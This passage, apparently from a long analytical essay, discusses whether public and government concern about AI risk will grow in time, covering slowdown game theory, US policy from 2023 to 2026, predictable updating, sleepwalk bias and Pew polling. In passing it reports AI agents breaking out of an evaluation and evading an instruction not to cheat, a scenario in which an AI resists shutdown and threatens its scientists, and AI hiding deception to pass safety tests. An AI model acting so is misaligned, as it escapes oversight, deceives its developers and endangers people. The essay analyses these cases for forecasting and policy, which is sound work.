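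David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who campaigns on AI risk, argued in 2026 that society can respond without a catastrophe happening first. In his experience, concern had grown for more than fifteen years, and very fast since the start of 2026. He thinks most people have not been paying attention or do not understand the situation, and that job losses, small incidents and public statements can change this. He also thinks comparisons with past disasters are misleading, because politicians could usually wait for the first disaster without risking their own lives. An AI catastrophe could kill them too, and he argues that if they understood this, they would take it as seriously as a possible war. He notes that governments seem to have understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one.

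A politician who comes to see AI as something like a hostile power has changed her basic picture of it. Krueger's argument therefore supports the idea that reframing can happen without a disaster, but gives much less support to the idea that reframing is unnecessary. One reader doubted that people would reframe AI without a disaster, because most people's beliefs are emotional and change when something visceral happens. The reader thought fiction might have that effect without anyone dying.

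In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, wrote a scenario of the coming decades in which even deadly incidents involving AI do little to change how society responds. In the 2030s, hackers publish a stolen medical AI model, and somebody uses it to create a virus that kills about 1,000 people. Journalists move on within a week, and governments pass no major laws in response. Another medical AI threatens the scientists it works with, hacks a large cluster of chips and resists attempts to turn it off. People soon forget such incidents, as they would an oil spill or a cryptocurrency scam.

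Stefan Schubert replied that people would react much more strongly than this. He argued that everyone understands oil spills, and one spill does not make people expect worse ones, whereas AI is new, poorly understood and more powerful every year. He calls the tendency to underestimate such reactions sleepwalk bias. In Hobbhahn's story, though, citizens still demand regulation, as people did for banks after the 2008 financial crisis, and governments respond with laws that achieve basically nothing. Evidence that people care about AI would count against the weak public reaction in Hobbhahn's story, but not against the ineffective laws.

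### Whether anyone would choose to slow down

Grace (2022) argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that many people who feared AI had dismissed slowing it without much thought, assuming that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. According to Grace, people do it all the time. For example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries also barely pursue human cloning, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it.

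Grace also thought it was fairly easy to convince people. She had discussed AI risk with strangers, including many drivers and a make-up artist, and never had much trouble. But a driver can agree with a passenger without giving anything up, so this is weak evidence that people would make sacrifices. Her more useful suggestion was that convincing many people may be unnecessary. She guessed that persuading the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would be enough for a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence for this.

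The usual objection is that someone less careful would win the race. The economist James Miller, one of the pessimists in Muehlhauser's collection, compared an AI company to a gambler who learns that the world will end if a horse with poor odds loses. The gambler bets everything on the horse, because his money would be worthless if it lost. Hanson replied that Miller's assumptions were extreme and unlikely, but did not explain why.

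Grace used a simple game to show that a dangerous race may not be a race at all. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI, which costs one unit. If only one of them builds it, the builder takes everything the other has, worth ten units. In this version both players should build whatever the other does. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that building, by either player or both, destroys everything they have. A player can then expect these payoffs:

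| | If the other player holds back | If the other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

The best choice is now to copy the other player. If each trusts the other to hold back, neither has any reason to build.

With the payoffs in the same game, a player should always build if the chance of destruction is below 45%, copy the other player if it is between 45% and 90%, and never build if it is above 90%. A president whose estimate rises from 5% to 40% therefore has no reason to change course, but a further rise to 50% would make a deal worthwhile.

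Grace says the numbers are made up, and the result depends heavily on how bad destruction is compared with losing everything to a rival. In the game, destruction is no worse. If it is ten times as bad, the level of risk at which a deal makes sense falls from 45% to about 8%. A leader who thinks extinction is roughly as bad as defeat by China would therefore have to see a very high risk before holding back, while one who thinks it is far worse could make a deal at a level of risk that many AI researchers already accept. So a change in how bad leaders think a catastrophe would be could matter more than a large increase in how likely they think it is.

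### Rules that miss the danger

Matthew Barnett worried less about apathy than about governments paying close attention to AI and still regulating it badly. His example was a 1998 American copyright law, which passed with strong support from both parties. The law banned getting around the digital locks on films and music, even for people whose copying was otherwise lawful, and some critics say it discouraged research on cryptography around the world. He feared that legislators who did not understand AI would rush into similar mistakes, so he wanted careful advice from experts more than mass campaigns.

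Grace was less worried, because slowing something down takes much less understanding than making it work well. The copyright law also illustrates this, since it may have held back a field of research that hardly anyone in Congress meant to affect. Clumsy rules could therefore be good enough for people who mainly want AI to slow down, but they are much less useful to people who want companies to find and fix a particular flaw in their systems.

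Deception is the most important such flaw, because an AI that hides its aims could pass an ordinary safety test. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told Matthew Barnett that he did not expect governments to adopt any testing regime that a deceptive AI could not fool. Barnett disagreed, giving a 60–90% probability that the United States would, before 2035, adopt rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. The rules might require companies to put a model in a realistic simulation, ask a separate "lie detector" model to judge its answers, or interrogate many slightly altered copies in the hope that one confesses. He did not claim that these methods would always work, but if they failed, he expected the evidence to accumulate and regulators to adjust.

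But regulators can adjust only if the failures are survivable. MIRI (2024) thinks nothing short of a worldwide halt is enough, so by its standard the rules Matthew Barnett expected would be inadequate even if governments designed them well. Barnett granted that alignment might be too difficult for any normal amount of regulation to be enough, but said he saw no strong evidence that it was. A critic replied that he had the burden of proof backwards, and that the risk people seemed willing to accept from AI, about 10%, was at least a thousand times what they accept from nuclear power.

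### What governments did from 2023 to 2026

Matthew Barnett's main evidence was Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies training the largest models to tell the government and share the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on his first day back in office in January 2025. An executive order, which one president can sign and the next can cancel, needs far less political will than a law.

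In 2024 California's legislature passed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down, and would have allowed the state to sue over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Those incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape control, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Few people in 2022 would have predicted such specific language about losing control of AI in an American statute. But the law lets companies decide how they test for such deception.

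Federal politicians were meanwhile arguing about whether states should regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. AI had become much more capable over the same two years, so a simple rule that better AI brings stricter regulation would have predicted federal policy poorly.

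Then the White House changed direction. In June 2026 an executive order called for developers to voluntarily give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and explicitly ruled out a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of a model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

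This shows that a government can take a leading company's best products off the market within days, without a new law or treaty. It happened before the Hugging Face attack in July, which gives some support to Krueger's view that governments do not need a disaster first. It is much weaker evidence that officials fear losing control of AI, because export controls are meant to keep technology from foreign rivals, and a government can use them while seeing AI purely as a valuable asset. Outsiders have little way of checking officials' motives, because the administration was still withholding details of its AI testing framework in November, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

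By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, and none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast AI improves.

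Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, which would be remarkably quick, they would start in July 2028. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is only a few months after that.

### How the predictions have fared

| Prediction | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2011: an obscure team builds powerful AI before the world notices | Failed as he pictured it |
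| Muehlhauser, 2013: more than a 10% chance of no visible signs | Signs came, as he thought fairly likely |
| Christiano, 2013: growing concern, perhaps years ahead | Held |
| Wei Dai, 2013: a possible scramble to slow AI, probably too late | Not yet due |
| Yudkowsky, 2017: no event makes alarm socially safe and action clearly due | Failed on talk, held on action |
| A prediction market, 2022: 7% chance that an event makes mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028 | Looks far too low |
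| Hobbhahn, 2022: people soon forget serious AI incidents, and no major law follows | Failed on memory, held so far on law |
| Matthew Barnett, 2023: rules grow stricter and wider as AI improves | Mixed |
| Matthew Barnett, 2023: 60–90% chance of US rules on testing for deception before 2035 | Not yet due |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Christiano and Wei Dai could both cite the events of 2026 as support. Researchers and governments have become more concerned, as Christiano expected, and politicians are looking for ways to slow AI down, as they would at the start of Dai's scramble. The two disagree about whether enough time is left, which can't be determined from the amount of concern.

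Yudkowsky correctly predicted in 2017 that people would not act on AI risk, but he was wrong that they would stay too embarrassed to discuss it. His own institute, MIRI, more or less said so in January 2024. It wrote that the public and policymakers had been more receptive than it expected, and that public statements by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, seemed to have been pivotal. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a 2023 Senate forum by asking those present for their "p(doom)", their probability of an AI catastrophe, a question MIRI would not have predicted at the start of that year. MIRI still thought opinion had to shift further before the world would change course.

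This also suggests that the 7% on the prediction market set up by one of Soares's readers was a serious mistake. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by the following May hundreds of AI scientists had signed the statement on extinction. It is arguable whether ChatGPT was the kind of event the market was meant to cover, but many researchers plainly did start to take the risk more seriously.

People can now say that AI might kill everyone without most of their colleagues laughing. But a fire alarm also gets people to act, and the companies have kept trying to build superintelligence. Talking about the risk can also become less acceptable again, as JD Vance's 2025 speech in Paris showed.

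Hobbhahn set his worst incidents in the 2030s, so it is early to judge his predictions. The Hugging Face attack somewhat resembles his rogue medical AI, and people did not forget it within a week. California sued OpenAI over it four months later (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). Schubert was right that people would find such an incident more disturbing than an oil spill, even though this one killed nobody. But by early December Congress had passed no major law in response, as in Hobbhahn's story.

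Grace's guess about company leaders has been only partly tested. In the summer of 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a petition asking that the government be able to slow AI development and coordinate this with other countries. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it, which he found very encouraging. But endorsing the petition doesn't commit a company to slowing down on its own. Grace may have underestimated how constrained even worried leaders feel by what their competitors do.

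Matthew Barnett correctly predicted that society would not ignore AI risk, when many people who shared his interests still assumed it would. His forecast about deception could also come true, but too late to matter much. It would be correct if Congress required excellent tests in 2034, but on Kokotajlo's timeline, the systems those tests were meant to detect would have appeared several years earlier.

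### The odds of a US–China deal

Forecasts for Plan A, the US–China slowdown, are more directly about whether the response will be strong enough. In the August 2026 Lawfare interview, the host reported that Kokotajlo had raised his probability for Plan A from 15% to 18% after the Hugging Face attack. His probability for Plan D, in which companies race at nearly full speed, fell from 30% to 20%.

So one alarming incident lowered the estimated probability of a race by ten percentage points, but raised that of a deal with China by only three. The other seven must have gone to responses in between or to a halt. If all seven went to Plan C, the overall risk of takeover would fall by about 2.5 percentage points, based on Lifland's estimates of the risk under each plan. That is a large reduction for one incident, but a deal would become likely before 2028 only if similar incidents kept happening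 and kept having the same effect.

The blogger Peter McCluskey is more hopeful. He wrote in a review of the plan that alarming events seem to be happening at roughly the rate needed to scare governments into something similar, though he had little confidence in this. He thought politicians were not yet taking the matter very seriously, but that opinion was moving fast enough to make their current views a poor guide to the next year. He expected the American government to become mostly open to the plan but to dislike the research transparency, which would end its lead. But Kokotajlo, who helped write the plan, put the odds against it at more than four to one.

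## How to reason about a forecast that concern will grow

Anyone who predicts that people will become more worried about AI should be able to explain why they are not that worried already. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this problem in a 2023 essay on what he called predictable updating, which means changing one's belief in a way one could have foreseen. He had noticed that many people who had not feared an AI catastrophe became much more afraid of one when a company released a better model. That made sense if they had not expected AI to improve so quickly, but those who had expected it were probably making a mistake, which Carlsmith suspected he had made himself.

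### What people can foresee about their own beliefs

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. If someone reasons consistently, her credence now equals the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If that average were higher, she could already see that her current credence was too low, and she should raise it now.

She can often predict which way her credence will move under this constraint, though many people think she cannot. Carlsmith imagines someone who is about to read an election result in a newspaper and is 99% sure that Donald Trump has won. She can be 99% sure that her credence is about to rise to 100%. Her expected credence is still 99%, because there is a 1% chance that it will drop to zero.

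His AI example concerns GPT-6, which was then a hypothetical future model. Someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her credence in a catastrophe today should therefore be:

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

She will probably become more worried, since there is an 80% chance that her credence will rise by 8 points. But there is also a 20% chance that it will fall by 32 points, so the expected change is zero.

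The rule also implies that there is at most a 1/*x* chance that her credence will ever grow *x*-fold. Suppose her credence is *p* and she has a chance *q* of reaching *x* times *p*. Those cases alone add *q* × *x* × *p* to her average future credence, even if her credence falls to zero in all the others. The average has to equal *p*, so *q* can't be more than 1/*x*. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% should therefore think it at most 50% likely that she will ever reach 2%, and at most 10% likely that she will ever reach 10%.

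This limit is severe for people with very low estimates. A sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in five million should see at most a one in 10,000 chance that her estimate will ever reach 0.2%. If she can easily imagine a future model raising it that far, her current estimate is too low. The same limit applies to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see at most a 1% chance that their estimate will ever drop to 99%.

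A person's current estimate of a risk should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. This hardly restricts her from expecting to become calmer. *My AI vibes are shifting* describes a fall in the estimated risk of catastrophe from about 5% to about 1% over a couple of years. A person at 5% could consistently have been 96% sure of such a fall, as long as she saw a 4% chance of learning that a catastrophe was practically certain. Carlsmith thought people should usually expect evidence to move them towards whatever they already think is true. So sceptics should usually expect to worry less as time passes, and a sceptic who keeps getting more worried has reason to doubt her original estimate.

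Grace suggested an exception to him. A woman in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will tell her so. She thinks a waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so she puts her chance of dying at 8%. There is an 80% chance that she will see no sign, which would raise her estimate to 10%. She can therefore predict that she will probably become more worried about something she rightly thinks is unlikely.

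Some fairly relaxed views about AI are like this. A person might think that AI as capable as people will probably arrive by 2070, and that humanity will probably be fine if it does. Each year that AI keeps improving lowers the chance that it will stall, so their worry should grow, but only a little. The woman in the boat goes from 8% to 10%, and the missing sign could not explain a jump to 50% after one mile.

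The exception also depends on the order in which evidence arrives. It holds only if she cannot hear from a mile away whether the waterfall is big. If researchers can find out early whether they can control very capable AI, a sceptic who is right might become calmer well before it arrives. One reader of Carlsmith's essay described someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of catastrophe every year until 2050 and none afterwards. That person should become less worried with each year they survive. Two people with similar, low estimates can therefore expect their own concern to move in opposite directions without either making a mistake.

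Carlsmith's own mistake was in a 2021 report on AI risk, which put the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. He also gave a 65% chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then, which implied he would be about 92% confident that things would turn out all right if such systems existed. He soon realised that he did not expect to feel that safe when facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. He more than doubled his estimate, a change he should have considered less than 50% likely beforehand. He advises people in this position to admit the error and move to the better number, even if it makes them look inconsistent.

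### Why the public's average can drift

The rule applies to a person's expectations about her own beliefs, so she can expect the public's average level of concern to rise or fall without being inconsistent. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) proved in *Information Validates the Prior* that when two people start with different beliefs, each expects new evidence to bring the other closer to her own view, and expects more informative evidence to bring the other closer still. The theorem requires some technical conditions, which always hold when there are only two possibilities, such as AI being dangerous or safe.

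Suppose Anne thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is dangerous, and Bob thinks there is a 10% chance. Both are about to see the result of a test that comes out alarming 80% of the time if AI is dangerous and 20% if it is safe.

| | Anne | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Credence now | 50% | 10% |
| Credence after an alarming result | 80% | 31% |
| Credence after a reassuring result | 20% | 3% |
| How likely they think an alarming result is | 50% | 26% |
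| What they expect the other's credence to be, on average | 17% | 36% |

Each of them expects their own credence to stay the same on average. But Anne expects Bob to become more worried, and Bob expects Anne to become less worried. The average of their credences is 30% today. Anne expects it to rise to about 33%, while Bob expects it to fall to about 23%.

They agree about the test, and neither reasons incorrectly. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) notes that such expectations are subjective and that only one of the two people can be correct. When someone who fears AI predicts that evidence will persuade the public, she is therefore mostly restating her own belief. Her prediction gives Bob no new reason to worry, but he will have one if new evidence does raise concern, because he expected the evidence to be reassuring.

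If two people start with the same beliefs and the same information, neither can expect evidence to shift the other. So a forecaster who says the public will learn to worry must already disagree with the public, know something it doesn't, or think it is reasoning badly. Staff at AI companies may well know things the public doesn't. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that they work with new models weeks before anyone else sees them, and have early data from the training of future models months ahead. So their predictions of public alarm deserve more weight than an outsider's, though some staff also gain from making their products sound powerful.

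Attitudes in real populations also change because people hear about an issue for the first time, copy their friends, or become old enough to be polled. People can also feel more worried without changing how likely they think any outcome is. So the rise in concern that Pew has recorded since 2021 doesn't show that anyone was reasoning badly or that AI has become more dangerous.

### When other people's future concern is a reason to worry now

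Anyone who can already foresee the evidence that will make people worried should be worried now. Carlsmith considers someone who puts the chance of catastrophe below one in a thousand because no leading scientific journal has published the case for it. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that such a paper will appear in the next decade, and that it would raise her credence to 1%. Her credence today should then be at least 10% of 1%, or one in a thousand. If she were almost sure that the paper would appear, her credence should already be close to 1%.

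If people will become worried because of fashion or fear, their future concern is not evidence of danger. A film could make millions of people afraid of AI without containing any new facts about it. The film would be relevant to predicting how legislators will vote, but not to estimating whether an AI system will escape.

The two can be difficult to separate, even in one's own mind. Carlsmith describes a person who says, from a comfortable distance, that she would put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if GPT-6 turned out to be scary smart. She then meets the model, her gut reacts, and she goes to 50%. In principle, someone could make money from this. She would agree in advance to sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, with the sale to go ahead only if the model is scary smart, because she thinks the ticket would then be worth $20. When the time came she would value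 it at $50 and still have to sell it for $30. (Collecting the winnings might be awkward.)

Someone who expects to become more worried may not be judging better when she does. A person who is afraid of flying knows that she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane, but she should not raise her estimate beforehand. Carlsmith trusts his future self more on AI, partly because he will know more by then. He also thinks that people struggle to take in something as unfamiliar as superintelligence until they see it, much as a young soldier can know that war is terrible without having grasped it. His trust seems reasonable for someone who works on AI risk full time, but less so for a member of the public whose main new information is that everyone else is frightened.

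*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is a first-person account of such a change in 2026. Its writer worked for an AI safety organisation and put the chance of catastrophe at between 5% and 15%, based mostly on feeling. The writer used to scoff at the idea that an AI being evaluated in a lab would decide to break out. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The writer now thinks a serious loss of control will happen unless society responds.

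The writer became more worried partly because of new information. They had not expected OpenAI to understand so little of what its agents were doing, or one of the agents to reason its way around an explicit instruction not to cheat. But they had for years been reading arguments that AI might behave like this, and had found them intellectually convincing without doing much about them. Someone else deciding how worried to be should count what the agents did as evidence. The writer's fear is mostly a reaction to the same facts, so counting it too would count them twice.

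Large groups can react in the same way. According to *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, ordinary Americans knew about Soviet scientific advances but stayed complacent about their own country's lead until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. By 1959 the annual budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, had tripled. The post argues that a warning shot mostly makes people see the significance of facts that were already available. If so, a forecaster who expects a warning shot to alarm the public can look up most of those facts today.

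### Sleepwalk bias

Schubert's reply to Hobbhahn, that people would react strongly to deadly AI incidents, applied an idea of his from several years earlier. *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (Schubert 2016) argues that forecasters too often imagine people sleepwalking into a disaster. Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do nothing to avert a bloody revolution. Others have predicted that the world would run out of resources, or that the Y2K bug would cause chaos, without allowing enough for what people would do about it.

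He suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how millions of people will respond to it. People also confuse warnings with predictions. A warning is about what will happen unless someone acts, while a prediction is what the speaker expects after allowing for what people are likely to do. The same person could warn of a 60% risk if nobody acts and predict a 10% one.

It is easy to count society's response twice. Someone who reads that an expert puts AI risk at 20% might halve the figure because they are sure governments will start taking the risk seriously. But if the expert had already allowed for that response, the 20% is an overall prediction and needs no further discount.

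Schubert did not claim that people always wake up. After readers challenged him, he listed five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

1. The catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react.
2. It is unclear whether it will happen, or the people who could act cannot easily observe it coming.
3. It is visible, but not salient enough to override more immediate concerns, especially for voters.
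4. Conflict gets in the way, or each party hopes that others will pay for the solution.
5. The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

AI fits this list closely. Experts disagree about whether a catastrophe is coming, few voters rank AI among their top issues, and the United States and China each fear that the other will cheat on a deal. On Kokotajlo's timeline, AI also meets the first condition. Whether it meets the fifth depends on how hard alignment turns out to be.

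Schubert also guessed that people do not distinguish enough between situations where sleepwalking is plausible and those where it isn't, so they expect too much of it in easy cases and too little in hard ones. AI looks like a hard case, so even if sleepwalk bias is real and common, it may give little reason for optimism about AI. Schubert thought the bias was only one consideration among several, and said that people who study existential risk might already have corrected for it, or overcorrected.

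Schubert's readers offered examples of the opposite error. In 1914, diplomats had more than a month to prevent a world war and failed. The Titanic took over two and a half hours to sink, and the crew still didn't fill the lifeboats. Before the 2008 financial crisis, traders could tell themselves that the authorities had solved recessions. Schubert replied that he had never denied that people sleepwalk into disasters, only that they do it as often as others expect.

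Another reader raised a more serious problem, which is that nobody had collected a representative sample of predicted disasters. Anyone can list disasters that people averted, and anyone else can list disasters that happened despite warnings. An accurate count would be difficult to make, because a disaster that people prevented looks much like one that was never coming. Suppose that forecasters predicted 20 disasters and 15 did not happen. That sounds like an excellent record. If ten of the 15 were never going to happen, though, people prevented only five out of ten real ones. (These numbers are invented too.)

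Even the famous examples are open to dispute. People often mock Thomas Malthus for predicting that the world would run out of food, but one reader pointed out that he said this would happen only if the population grew without limit, which makes it a warning in Schubert's terms. The world also avoided nuclear war during the Cold War, but another reader objected that several near misses followed by the surprising collapse of the Soviet Union hardly count as people foreseeing a disaster and finding a way to avoid it. And no list of past disasters can include one that killed everybody, because there would be no survivors to record it.

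### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Schubert thought that warnings are often weak because everyone knows that somebody will act. A forecast that disaster is likely even after allowing for what people will do is much more alarming, and it may prompt enough extra action to make itself false. Optimistic forecasts can also make themselves false. If campaigners and donors believe that society is certain to respond to AI, they may stop doing the work that would have made it respond.

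*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that climate scientists often sound more pessimistic in the popular press than in their papers because they fear that a forecast which allowed for new policies would reduce the worry that leads to those policies. Emphasising the worst case for this reason is understandable, but it makes their public statements hard to use as estimates.

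A reader of the post replied that an accurate forecast usually still exists. Suppose the risk of a disaster is 40% if the official forecast is zero, and falls by 0.3 percentage points for each percentage point in the forecast, because people take more precautions. A forecast of 40% would be too high, since it would lower the risk to 28%, and a forecast of 5% would be much too low, since the risk would be 38.5%. A forecast of 31% would be accurate, because it would produce a risk of about 31%.

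This works as long as people respond smoothly. Suppose instead that a government does nothing unless the forecast is above 25%, and then passes a law that cuts the risk from 40% to 10%. No forecast can be right, because any forecast above 25% leads to a risk of 10%, and any forecast of 25% or less leaves the risk at 40%. This could happen with AI, since a bill either passes or fails.

The post recommends conditional forecasts, which give the risk separately for each response. In the last example, a forecaster could put the risk at 40% without the law and 10% with it, and both figures would stay true whatever the government did. Greenblatt and Lifland each estimate the risk of takeover this way, with a separate figure for each plan. Conditional forecasts also show decision makers how much their choice matters. But they don't predict that choice, so someone deciding whether to rely on a government's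 response still needs a forecast of what the government will do.

### How little present attitudes reveal

In *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI*, the alignment researcher Seth Herd argues that extending the trend in today's polls is a poor way to forecast concern about AI, because most people have not yet met the kind of AI that would frighten them. The chatbots of late 2024 had no lasting goals and did nothing while the user was away, so people could be impressed without being afraid. Herd expected feelings to change once AI could act by itself and keep pursuing its own plans. He also thought that most experts who dismissed the danger did not expect such AI soon, and would lose their main reason for being calm if it visibly arrived.

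Herd developed the idea in late 2025 in *A country of alien idiots in a datacenter*, predicting that companies would give AI agents jobs slightly beyond their abilities, because an agent that does half the work can still save money. The agents would make strange and alarming mistakes in front of millions of people, who would come to see AI as a new and untrustworthy species. He guessed that this would happen before it was entirely too late, but admitted that a company might be finishing a much more dangerous system at the same time.

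One commenter expected governments to keep the most powerful models secret, so the public would see clumsy agents while the secret models were already dangerous. Herd agreed that a great deal depends on this gap between public and secret models. Another commenter noted that in *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, the public strongly dislikes the leading AI company by August 2027 and development continues anyway. Herd answered that his own scenario gives the public more time with AI agents before the dangerous systems arrive.

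Events in 2026 support part of Herd's argument. Axios reported in September that most of the American backlash had been about job losses, deepfakes, electricity bills and data centres. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". The Hugging Face attack had already shaken Washington, and by the following afternoon politicians from both parties were expressing alarm. Someone who had extrapolated from the trend in politicians' statements in the spring would not have predicted this. However, Herd had expected incompetent agents to cause the alarm, whereas the agents in that attack alarmed people because they were capable.

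Herd concedes in a footnote that attitudes to current AI are some evidence about attitudes to more powerful AI. His argument does not guarantee that people will respond well. He feared that AI would become a party issue like climate change, where public belief fell even as the evidence mounted. One of his readers predicted that Republicans would favour faster development and Democrats more safety. The alarm in September came from both parties, which counts against that prediction so far. Herd also thought a panic might slow American companies enough for China to overtake them, or lead the American government to take control of the most advanced projects. Government control seemed to him the least bad outcome.

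### Whether concern would grow in time

In the account of the Hugging Face attack, the writer still believes that politicians and the public will respond to AI. The writer had thought they had five to ten years, which seemed enough time for people to mobilise and for governments to pass laws. The writer now takes seriously the possibility of a catastrophe within six months to two years, and so thinks the response could come too late even if it succeeds in every other respect.

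An example with invented numbers shows how much timing matters. Suppose dangerous AI has a 30% chance of arriving after 1.5 years, a 30% chance of arriving after 4.5 years, and a 40% chance of arriving after 10 years. Concern could grow steadily and reach the level needed for an adequate response in six years. Or it could stay too low until some event makes it jump to that level, with a 25% chance of such a jump each year. The chance of a jump within *t* years is then 1 − 0.75<sup>*t*</sup>.

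| Danger arrives after | Probability | Is steady growth in time? | Chance that a jump is in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 30% | No | 35% |
| 4.5 years | 30% | No | 73% |
| 10 years | 40% | Yes | 94% |
| Overall | | 40% | 70% |

In this example, a forecaster who is certain that concern will grow steadily to the necessary level should put the chance of a timely response at only 40%. A forecaster who expects no steady growth, but thinks a jump is fairly likely each year, should put it at about 70%.

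The comparison depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If steady growth took four years instead of six, it would also come in time in 70% of cases. If the chance of a jump were 10% a year instead of 25%, a jump would come in time in about 42% of cases, hardly more often than steady growth over six years.

Laws also take time to have an effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act, for example, would take effect 18 months after passing. If the response in the example takes that long once concern is high enough, the chance that a jump comes in time falls from 70% to about 54%. For steady growth the chance stays at 40%, because seven and a half years is still less than ten. People counting on a sudden change in attitudes therefore have a strong reason to draft laws and build inspection methods beforehand.

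The example also treats jumps and danger as independent, but they probably aren't. When AI improves quickly, the danger comes sooner, but alarming events may also come more often. If the yearly chance of a jump were 50% in the case where danger arrives after 1.5 years, the overall chance of being in time, without the legal delay, would rise from 70% to about 79%. If that yearly chance were only 10% because companies or governments hid their best systems, the overall chance would fall to about 64%.

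Averages would conceal all of this. In the example, a response three months faster would gain nothing, because the danger never arrives between 4.5 and 10 years. But the danger arrives after 5.8 years on average, and steady growth takes six, so a forecaster who compared only those two numbers would think that the response was about ten weeks late and that campaigners could solve the problem by speeding it up by three months.

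Someone who predicts that concern will grow should say, for each of several dates, how likely it is that concern will be high enough by then and how likely it is that dangerous AI will have arrived. Matthew Barnett's forecast of American rules on testing for deception gave a probability only for 2035, so the chance of such rules by 2028 could be good or almost zero.

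## What surveys show about public concern

Americans became much more worried about AI between 2022 and 2023 but have hardly become more worried since, by Pew Research Center's yearly measure. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the results up to June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults.

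| Year | More excited, all adults | More concerned, all adults | Concerned, 18–29 | Concerned, 30–49 | Concerned, 50–64 | Concerned, 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 15% | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 10% | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 11% | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 10% | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 9% | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

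The share of Americans who are mostly concerned about AI has risen 15 points since 2021, and 14 of those points came in a single year, around the time ChatGPT became famous. The share has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, even though AI has improved greatly. A forecaster in 2023 who extended the trend of the previous two years would have expected it to reach about three-quarters by 2026.

Overall concern has stayed flat, but it has changed a lot within age groups. Since 2023, concern has risen from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fallen from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. The fall in the older group is hard to explain if better AI simply makes people more worried.

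Pew's question can miss a change in how strongly people feel. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times. Questions about strength of feeling suggest that concern has grown somewhat. In a Fox News poll in December 2025, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 30% of Americans were angry about AI in August 2026, up from 19% in late 2024.

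Other measures have moved unevenly. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026 in which 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. By September the figure was 53%, so this looks like another jump followed by a pause. According to Gallup (2026), trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose for two years, then fell from 31% to 27% in 2026.

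### Fear of extinction

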